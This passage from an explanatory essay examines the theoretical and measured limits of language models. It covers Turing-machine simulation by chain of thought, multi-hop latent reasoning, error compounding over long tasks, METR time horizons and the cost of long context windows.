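The results about computers use the Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next. A transformer has no tape, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move.

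To produce the next token, the transformer has to find the symbol under the head. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left, writing a symbol in the current cell before each move. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. The transformer then searches its chain for the latest step at which the head was at cell 1, which was the second step. The machine now reads the symbol written in that step. If the head had never been at cell 1 before, the transformer would look up that cell in the original input. The last part of the network then applies the rule table to produce the next token.

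The difficult part is matching the positions. Attention computes averages, so the first stage gives the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens, and that number is different at every token. Cell 1 might appear as 1/3 at one point in the chain and as 1/2 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call a layer-norm hash. It uses the rescaling step that transformers already contain to turn a pair of numbers into a vector of length 1:

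φ(*x*, *y*) = (*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*) / √(2*x*² + 2*y*²)

Dividing *x* and *y* by the same number doesn't change φ(*x*, *y*), so if *i* is the number of tokens in the average, φ(*x*/*i*, 1/*i*) equals φ(*x*, 1). Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if they stand for the same cell, so attention can pick out the right steps.

Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. A transformer with one fixed set of weights can therefore run any program given in its input.

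### More realistic assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction differs from commercial language models in several ways. Its attention gives equal weight to the highest-scoring positions and none to the rest, whereas ordinary softmax attention gives every position some weight. It slightly changes the rescaling step and prevents each position from attending to itself. Its numbers also need more bits as the chain gets longer, while real models round them to 16 or even 8 bits. A critic could reasonably suspect that the result depends on these idealisations.

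*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) removes most of that worry by constructing Turing machine simulations that use softmax attention and heavy rounding. The internal values are all −1, 0 or 1, so the network can correct an error of up to a quarter by moving a value back to the nearest of the three. Softmax attention comes close to the idealised kind when the gap β between the best score and the next is large enough. With n tokens, the total error in the attention weights is at most 2*n*e^(−β), which is about 0.004 for a million tokens and a gap of 20. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format would be enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens.

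The network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest chain it has to handle, so no single network of this kind covers chains of every length. No physical computer has unlimited memory either. Brösamle and Eckstein list one construction that uses softmax attention and keeps the network fixed, but it needs exponentially more tokens than the machine takes steps.

The analysis also covers summarised chains, in which the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that alone. The context then needs to be only as long as the memory of the machine being simulated requires, not as long as its whole history. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search procedure, with training examples of at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which required between 1 and 9 million tokens.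 Without summaries, six-layer models did badly on long chains. Adding two layers solved the problem, but using more precise numbers made almost no difference, as the theory for low-precision models would suggest.

Another way to give a model more computation is padding, which means adding meaningless filler tokens to the input. Padding lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't give it more sequential steps. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find that padded transformers solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if their precision grows with the input. If the precision stays constant, they solve exactly those in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine in general whether a long list of votes contains more yeses than noes. Neither the type of attention nor the network's width changes these results, provided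 the network has enough room to tell the positions apart.

Looping does add sequential steps. Svete and colleagues show that if a padded model repeats a block of layers about log *n* times, it can solve problems beyond constant depth. That is enough to track the cups, since combining the swaps in pairs takes about log *n* rounds. A fixed number of loops isn't enough, and He and colleagues point out that neither is a fixed number of the continuous thoughts used in Coconut.

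### Claims that language models can never be general

Several papers use results of this type to argue that language models have a fundamental limit. But a limit that people and ordinary computers share is no reason to think that language models will fall short of human intelligence. Some of the arguments are also no longer convincing when a model can write out its reasoning or use tools.

Chen, Liang and Lin, in *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, prove that a transformer of constant depth and logarithmic precision cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity *n*. They conclude that further progress requires designs other than transformers. Their result restricts models that answer in a single pass, and a person who had to answer every question after a fixed number of mental steps would face a similar restriction. But a chain of thought makes the number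 of sequential steps grow with the problem, so the result doesn't justify their conclusion for models that reason before they answer. Chen and colleagues also prove that a model of limited size cannot perform every basic operation on longer inputs, but any machine of limited size, including a brain, has limits of that sort.

The arguments in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) apply to much more than transformers. One of them lists all the models in some class as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to each question *s*ᵢ as something other than model *h*ᵢ's answer, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The same argument works for any list of computer programs, and for people if a program could reproduce their answers. It doesn't identify a question that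 all models get wrong, because *h*₅ may answer *s*₄ correctly. And because the correct answers are defined only to disagree with the models, the errors needn't concern anything people want to know.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions, but their proof contains a slip. It assigns question *s*ₖ to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it still guarantees only one failure per model. A schedule that returns to every model infinitely often would repair the proof. The theorem is therefore true, but it has the same weakness as the simpler version.

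Mohsin and colleagues' other main argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. They deduce that any language model which always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. The same is true of any other program that always answers, and there is no evidence that people can solve the problem in general. A system that may decline to answer can avoid errors, though it will leave many questions unanswered. For example, it could run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know".

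Mohsin and colleagues have a stronger argument that a finite model can't memorise an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. But people can't either, and both people and models can look facts up. None of this explains why a model invents a reference or gets a simple sum wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) acknowledges that its related argument doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational capabilities. Those errors matter most for whether a model can do a person's job.

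*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues from the amount of computation a language model performs that models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify that the results are correct. A single pass does have a limit of this kind. A given model reading *n* tokens performs a number of operations roughly proportional to *n*², because attention compares pairs of tokens. If a task needs *n*³ operations, one pass is not enough for large *n*.

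Each token in a chain of thought adds another pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that, for an input of *n* tokens, a chain of *t* tokens brings the total to about (*n* + *t*)² operations. Ignoring constant factors, a task that takes *n*³ operations therefore needs a chain of at least about 30,000 tokens when *n* = 1,000. Capping the length of the response would bring back a limit, but a person with an hour to work or a computer with a time limit faces a similar one. A model with a programming tool can also use ordinary software for the heavy computation.

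The claim about verification is better supported in one special case that he and his colleagues consider, where a grader reads a chain of reasoning and judges it in a single pass. The grader can check each step that follows easily from earlier ones. But if a step depends on a long serial computation that is not written out, the grader would have to redo that computation, which it cannot do in one pass. This is a problem for automatic graders that use little compute, but a grader that can write its own chain of reasoning or run a program can avoid it.

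### From capacity to ability

Ruthenis gives two reasons for accepting that the algorithm of human intelligence is in the search space, and the second is stronger. The first is the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs and allows the network to be as large as necessary. It doesn't cover what a network of fixed depth can do as the input gets longer, which is where the TC⁰ limit applies. The second reason is that a chain of thought permits recursion to any depth, which later proofs support.

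The premise is therefore about as secure as the assumption that a computer could in principle reproduce human thinking. If the brain did something no computer can do, that would be a problem for every approach to AI on digital computers. The premise is also secure on the strict reading, since the current recipe already includes chains of thought.

But the proofs guarantee very little about efficiency. Suppose that simulating one second of brain activity took 10¹⁵ elementary steps. A transformer that wrote one token per step would need 10¹⁵ tokens for that second. A real model does far more computation in each pass than the machine in the proof, and it might reach the same conclusions in far fewer steps. Whether it can depends on the task and doesn't follow from the ability to run any program.

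If no setting of a transformer's weights can solve a problem, no training method will help. A construction shows only that some setting works, and training may never find it. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use their intermediate steps well.

Tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3, a family of openly available models, show how large the gap can be. They described their rearrangement task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt stated the result of every rotation from every orientation, so a model only had to look up one entry after another. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model named the right final orientation 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent of the time after eight. Without a chain, no model in the family scored above 3 percent at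 any length. These scores were just as low on two easier versions of the task that shallow circuits can solve at every length, so the TC⁰ limit doesn't explain them. The limit also doesn't explain why the 32-billion-parameter model often failed within eight look-ups even when it could write out its steps.

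## Do reasoning steps combine into correct conclusions?

The Qwen3 model that lost track within eight look-ups could presumably have done any one of them. Language models can often do each step of a problem correctly but fail to combine the steps into a correct result. This happens even with two-step questions if a model has to answer in a single forward pass.

### Two facts in one forward pass

Anyone who knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he married Yoko Ono can answer the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unstated middle term, John Lennon, the bridge. With a chain of thought, a language model writes down the bridge and reads it back. Without one, it has to find the bridge in its earlier layers and use it in the later ones. A correct answer is weak evidence of combining the two facts, because the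 model may have memorised the answer from a text that states it.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on many paraphrases. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that requires both facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, so that the models could learn what such questions require. The test used the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the individual facts and answered the two-hop questions well with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one.

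The order in which the network stores the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. If the second fact is in an earlier layer than the first, the model retrieves the bridge too late to use it. But facts scattered at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, which should give an accuracy near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the layers above, and this didn't help. Neither did an extra training signal that pushed the model to represent the bridge partway through the network.

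The models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B also sometimes succeeded when only the first fact was invented. For example, it was trained on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then was asked who created that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 64 percent if it had always combined them correctly. It scored about 20 percent. This shows that the model can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, though it usually failed to.

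Balesni and colleagues suspect that learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to represent Hay as a word to output, whereas the second step needs Hay as something to look up. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) supports this. Shi fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts such as a person's new citizenship, then asked questions that used the new country as the bridge between two facts. The models answered about 30 percent correctly. Shi then replaced the vector at the bridge with the one the original model produces when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. On one form of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from less than 30 percent to about 55, so the second step worked more often when it had a usable input.

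A training method that aims for the same vector brought accuracy to 62 to 71 percent. On the same questions, the original models scored only 51 to 54 percent using facts they had learned in pretraining. So the failure to use newly taught facts seems to come largely from how fine-tuning stores them. But fine-tuning can't explain why these models combine their older knowledge only about half the time.

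### Running the same layers twice

Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch offer a more general explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer network a large set of made-up facts, only some of which also appeared in two-hop examples. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had appeared in such examples. Otherwise it never did better than chance, however long training continued.

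Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the layers handle facts. When the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to do the second retrieval, which they have not been trained to do for that fact. This suggests looping the network, since a second pass through the same layers can retrieve anything the first could. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the network answered all the types of question it had previously failed.

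Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found the same with a four-layer network and 40,000 facts. Without looping, the network never combined facts that it had seen only in isolation. Looping through the four layers twice brought some success, but a network with eight separate layers failed despite doing the same amount of computation. On longer chains, a network trained with eight loops on questions of up to 12 hops could answer questions of up to 19 hops if it ran for more loops during the test. Too many loops made its answers worse, a problem known as overthinking.

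These networks are tiny and their facts are arbitrary symbols, so the experiments can't show how much looping would help a commercial model. But they make it unlikely that two-hop failures come from a general inability to reason. An ordinary transformer may store the second fact in layers that run before it has worked out the bridge, and either looping or writing the bridge down lets it run those layers again.

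### Larger models

Language models learn two-hop reasoning slowly in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required following one link before retrieving a birth year. Guessing would score 33 percent. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 percent, and all the smaller ones stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

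The best commercial models have gone well beyond this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested them in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). One question asked which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few texts are likely to answer such an odd question, so memorisation is a less plausible explanation than for "Imagine". Without a chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60 percent of the two-hop questions and a third of the three-hop ones, while GPT-4, from 2023, answered about a tenth of the two-hop questions. All the models were close to chance on four-hop questions.

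Writing out the steps still makes a large difference. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 967 multiple-choice questions with four steps each, including some mathematics. One question asks for a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*. The party began N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, N is 35, and the party is Fine Gael, which began in 1933. With four options per question, GPT-5.4 scored 49 percent when it answered directly and 71 percent when it used a chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 55 to 73 percent.

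Missing knowledge accounts for only part of the errors. Even when the models could answer all four steps separately, they got only about 60 percent of the full questions right without a chain of thought. Using one raised accuracy by about 22 points. Gu and colleagues also found that, without a chain of thought, the models got the last step wrong 33 percent of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers and about 28 percent of the time when they were given the correct ones.

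With a chain of thought, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the four separate steps was 94, 96, 93 and 80 percent. Multiplying these gives 66 percent. Lucky guesses would raise the expected score to about 75 percent, slightly above the model's actual score of 71 percent. Multiplying the accuracies therefore predicts the result fairly well over four steps.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three problems at increasing sizes, including deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list and whether a route connects two points in a network. With reasoning turned off, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. The circuit limits on a single pass can't explain the failure on the list problem, because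 shallow circuits can determine which symbol is more common.

A model also has to recognise that a task requires combining steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, showed models examples in which one symbol meant "replace each word with its opposite" and another meant "swap the two words". With both symbols, "Eager Proud" should become "Humble Listless". Examples of the combined task helped, but adding examples of the separate operations tended to lower accuracy, because the models often carried out only one. Liu and colleagues used mostly older open models, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

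### The argument that errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, argues that producing text one token at a time makes long answers unreliable. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports one presentation of the argument. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, all *n* tokens are acceptable with probability

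*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of success is 37 percent after 100 steps and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that this chance halves roughly every 0.69/*e* steps, where *e* is the error rate. That is about 70 steps at a 1 percent error rate and 700 at 0.1 percent. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the length a model can manage. The same formula looked encouraging when Douglas and Bricken used it to explain why models fail on longer tasks, but LeCun stresses that a model will always fail if the task is long enough.

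The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are uncorrelated, that the model cannot recover from them, that the error rate is constant, and that every token is critical. A chain of thought can contain a clumsy sentence or an abandoned approach and still reach the right answer, so *e* should count only errors that ruin the result. That rate is much lower than the rate at which a model writes something wrong.

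*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a LessWrong essay, quotes a supporter of LeCun on why a model might be unable to recover from its own mistakes. A model trained to imitate human text learns to continue what people write. In a chess commentary, it may write that a player has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model's training didn't cover this situation, and it continues as if the statement were true. The supporter thinks the remedy would be a vast collection of the model's mistakes with corrections, which nobody is likely to write.

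Another commenter replied that models often give a wrong estimate in a chain of thought and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. The supporter accepted this for factual errors but argued that a second claim was much stronger. If a model's predictions differ at all from the patterns in human text, the probability that a person would have written its exact output shrinks exponentially with length. That is true, but as the essay's author noted, the model doesn't need to reproduce a text that a particular person might have written. Each continuation only needs to make sense given what came before.

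Reinforcement learning also weakens the supporter's case. The model trains on its own outputs, including flawed ones, and is rewarded when it recovers from an error and reaches the right answer, so no one has to write the corrections by hand.

### What repair can achieve

Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's model with one in which work can go off track and return. If work goes off track with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, then in the long run it is on track a fraction *r*/(*r* + *e*) of the time. With *e* = 1 percent and *r* = 20 percent, that fraction is about 95 percent, and it doesn't fall as the task gets longer. Miranda proposes testing which model fits real systems better but gives no results. The recoverable model also doesn't apply to errors that no later step can undo, such as a payment to the wrong person.

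Repetition can reduce errors even when a model can't recognise them. Suppose it does each step three times and keeps the answer that at least two tries agree on. The step fails only if two or three tries are wrong, which has a probability of

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

For *e* = 1 percent, this is about 0.03 percent. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 74 percent of the time and takes three times the computation.

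The calculation holds only if the tries are independent. A model that misreads an instruction once may misread it every time, and then the majority answer is wrong too. If the total error rate is still 1 percent but one error in five is of this kind, voting cannot bring the rate below 0.2 percent.

| How the model does each step | Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
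|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three independent tries | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |
| Majority of three, with one error in five repeated in every try | 0.22% | 80% | 11% |

More votes would hardly improve the last row, because the repeated errors alone affect 0.2 percent of steps. A model needs another kind of check to catch these errors, such as running a program or asking a person.

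Correlation between errors at different steps of a task can raise the success rate on long tasks. If a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 2 percent per step on the rest, its average error rate is 1 percent. It completes about half of all 1,000-step tasks, whereas a model with a 1 percent error rate on every task would complete almost none. The average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of success on long tasks unless one also knows how the errors are distributed.

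### Puzzles and long calculations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and one type of optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time, and performance dropped quickly as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues argued that models match parts of a problem to calculations from their training data, and that errors in the parts then add up. These measurements predate reasoning models and are now mainly of historical interest.

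*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported a similar decline in models trained to reason at length. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew, and giving them the algorithm didn't help much. Past a certain difficulty, they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

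In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could output. The models could solve a large Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program that prints the moves. Another puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. Some versions of it had no solution, so the models failed those versions whatever they answered.

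The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the versions it concerns, but the objection about length explains only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, far beyond the 64,000 limit. A solution for ten disks would need only about 10,000, yet models were already failing at that size.

The collapse may look more dramatic than it is. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move could look like a sudden loss of ability. A model that made errors on 0.1 percent of moves, without correcting any errors, would solve 88 percent of puzzles with seven disks, 36 percent with ten and 0.03 percent with 13. A constant error rate would not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, although Lawsen notes that they sometimes stopped listing moves to save space.

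*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests carrying out a plan separately from devising one. The model receives a list of words with a number for each, and has to keep a running total as new words arrive. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and planning needed. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when small models were already nearly perfect on a single step. This fits the formula, since raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes little difference on a short test but makes the half-life ten times as long.

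They also found that errors were not independent. When they put mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers without making the record longer, its later answers got worse, so the decline was separate from the loss of accuracy that long inputs can cause. Making the model larger did not remove the effect, but training it to reason before answering did. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one response. So LeCun's supporter was right that a model's own mistakes can lead to more mistakes, but wrong to treat this as a permanent feature of generating one token at a time.

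*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) went much further by adding software around the model. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small, inexpensive model produced one move, based on the current position and the previous move. The software repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because they were more likely to be wrong and their errors might share a cause.

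The voting rule is powerful when errors are independent. If two candidate answers compete and the right one gets each vote with probability *p*, it reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With a lead of three votes and an error rate of 1 percent per vote, each move has about a one in a million chance of being wrong, which gives a 34 percent chance of finishing the puzzle. At an error rate of 0.2 percent per vote, the chance of finishing exceeds 99 percent. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error.

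This shows that a language model can contribute reliably to a very long chain of steps. But people had divided the task into single moves and put the strategy for choosing them into the prompt, so the model never had to decide what the steps were. Deciding that is a large part of most professional work, and it is harder to settle by voting because two good plans may have no step in common.

### Time horizons

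METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on whole tasks that they must plan themselves. It records how long each task takes skilled people, then fits an S-shaped curve to the models' success rate against the logarithm of that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

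In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these results. If a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* · log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon.

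Claude Opus 4.5's results are far from this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but the fitted value was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than a model with a constant failure rate would.

A mixture of tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose that 70 percent of tasks suit the model and have a half-life of ten hours, while the other 30 percent have a half-life of 20 minutes. The combined success rate is then about 80 percent at 27 minutes and 50 percent at 4 hours 49 minutes, close to the values for Opus 4.5. The average failure rate isn't constant, even though the rate for each kind of task is. Real tasks surely fall into more than two kinds, but the example shows that Ord's model could be correct for each kind of task and still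 fail for the whole set.

Failures may also become less likely as a task goes on, because a model that has understood the instructions and chosen a workable approach is past the riskiest part and can test and repair the rest. Human time is also an imperfect measure of the number of steps. A person may need an hour to look up facts that the model already has. The fitted curve adds some uncertainty, since METR uses the same S-shape for every model, and a few surprising failures on short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80 percent horizon.

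METR's newest estimates are near the limit of what it can measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision with more long tasks, put Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks involve software and have results a computer can score, so the horizon may be much shorter for work where success is harder to define.

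A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many jobs. Under Ord's model, a system with a 16-hour half-life could do only about 14 minutes of work at 99 percent reliability. The result for Opus 4.5 suggests that the true figure could be even lower, but it also gives some reason for hope. If failures come mainly from certain kinds of task, developers can train on those tasks, or users can assign them to people. Only fewer errors per step or better checking will help if every kind of task has the same steady failure rate.

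## How much a model can hold in its context window

A job that takes a person several weeks produces a long record of instructions, documents and failed attempts. A language model can use only the part of that record in its context window. Ruthenis thought a longer window could never make up for the lack of lasting learning, because the window would have to hold something like a human lifetime of experience.

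### What length costs

In each layer, an attention head computes three vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head takes the inner product of its query with the key of every earlier token. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values, which carry the information from those tokens. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 inner products per head, which is 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million.

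The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is called the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and 128 numbers per key or value. Each number usually takes up 2 bytes, so each token needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens would need about 330 GB, more than twice as much memory as the model's weights.

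Computation also becomes a problem. In this model, 64 query heads share the 8 key-value heads. Once the text reaches about 53,000 tokens, comparing a new token with the earlier ones takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the forward pass. At a million tokens, it would take about 19 times as much.

Suppose a person hears and reads 20,000 words a day. Over 30 years, that is 219 million words, or about 290 million tokens at four tokens for every three words. The cache for this text would take about 95 TB, and every user with a different history would need a separate one. A million-token window would fill up in 37 days. The estimate leaves out everything the person saw or did without words. Ruthenis's objection seems right for a model of this design.

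### Making attention cheaper

Newer designs need far less memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on two open models with windows of a million tokens. The models alternate between two kinds of attention:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the cache entries of about four neighbouring tokens into one, then selects some of the merged entries for each new token to read. It also keeps a small number of recent entries.
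- **Heavily compressed attention** merges many more tokens into each entry, but every new token reads all the merged entries.

vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, puts the compression at between 4 and 128 times. At those rates, a million tokens become about 250,000 entries in one kind of layer and fewer than 8,000 in the other. The models also use a single vector as both key and value, which halves the memory again.

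With a million tokens in the window, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27 percent of the computation per new token and 10 percent of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the computation and 7 percent of the cache. The previous model was already efficient, so the reduction is larger compared with a more conventional design. Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the new models' cache is roughly 2 percent of the size it would be with 8 ordinary key-value heads and 2 bytes per number.

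If that ratio held for the 80-layer example, a million tokens would need about 7 GB and the 30 years of words about 2 TB. That is a lot of memory for one user, but a data centre could supply it, so the storage part of Ruthenis's objection is much weaker than it was in 2023. DeepSeek's models still accept only about 1/290 of the tokens in those 30 years of words, and being able to look up all that text may not be the same as having learned from it.

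These savings are constant factors, so a text ten times as long still needs a cache about ten times the size. The running summary in a state-space layer takes up the same memory after a million tokens as after a thousand, but it must lose details once the text contains more information than it can hold. Designers can combine the two approaches, for example by keeping ordinary attention in one layer in four and using running summaries in the rest. The cache then shrinks to about a quarter of its size, and the model can still look up exact words in the layers with attention.

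Compressed attention has a similar drawback. A single entry that stands for 128 tokens probably can't preserve every name and number in them, and the selection step may skip an entry that turns out to matter. Whether this happens often enough to be a problem depends on the task.

### How much of the window is usable

The advertised length of a context window is the number of tokens a model accepts. A common way to test whether the model can use them is to hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and ask about it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that leading models now pass such tests reliably with over a million tokens.

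The question in these tests often repeats words from the needle, which makes the needle easy to find. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) designed a test without this shortcut. In one example, the needle is that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't include the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, so the model has to make that connection while it searches.

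Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest text at which it keeps at least 85 percent of its score on very short texts. GPT-4o, which has a 128,000-token window, scored 99.3 percent on very short texts and 69.7 percent on texts of 32,000 tokens. Its effective length was about 8,000 tokens.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small open models. On questions that share little wording with the passage that answers them, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 percent at 32,000. On more conventional questions, where the wording tends to overlap, its score fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 percent over the same range. The paper also tests a change to how models use a token's position. This change raised the score of the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B at 32,000 tokens from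 17.2 to 29.1 percent, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

Larger and newer models also do worse as texts get longer. *ATLAS* (2026) tests 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fall by roughly the same number of points each time the length doubles. Beyond that, some scores decline gradually while others drop suddenly. Models that reason before answering do better at every length.

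How quickly a model's performance declines as the text gets longer also depends on how much of the text the task requires. Zhang and colleagues compare three kinds of task. Finding one needle requires a single fact, however long the text is. In OOLONG, the model has to work out what kind of answer each short question in a long list calls for and then combine the results, so the work grows in proportion to the length. A variant called OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries, so the work grows faster than the length. A list of 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs.

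GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, scored 44 percent on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens but 0.1 percent on OOLONG-Pairs at only 32,000 tokens. A single figure for usable length would be misleading, because the same model can find one fact in a very long text and fail at an exhaustive comparison in a much shorter one.

### Why length does harm

Mohsin and colleagues argue that usable length grows more slowly than advertised length, and one of the causes they name is crowding in the attention weights. Suppose one earlier token is relevant and its score exceeds the score of each of the others by β. With *n* tokens in total, its share of the attention is

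1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*^(−β))

If the relevant token's attention score exceeds every other token's by β = 10, it gets 96 percent of the attention among a thousand tokens but only 2 percent among a million. Getting 96 percent among a million would require a gap of about 17. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, so training might be able to provide it, and crowding is not an absolute barrier. Mohsin and colleagues also point out that models see few examples of very distant positions in training, and that the signals that encode position become less informative over long distances.

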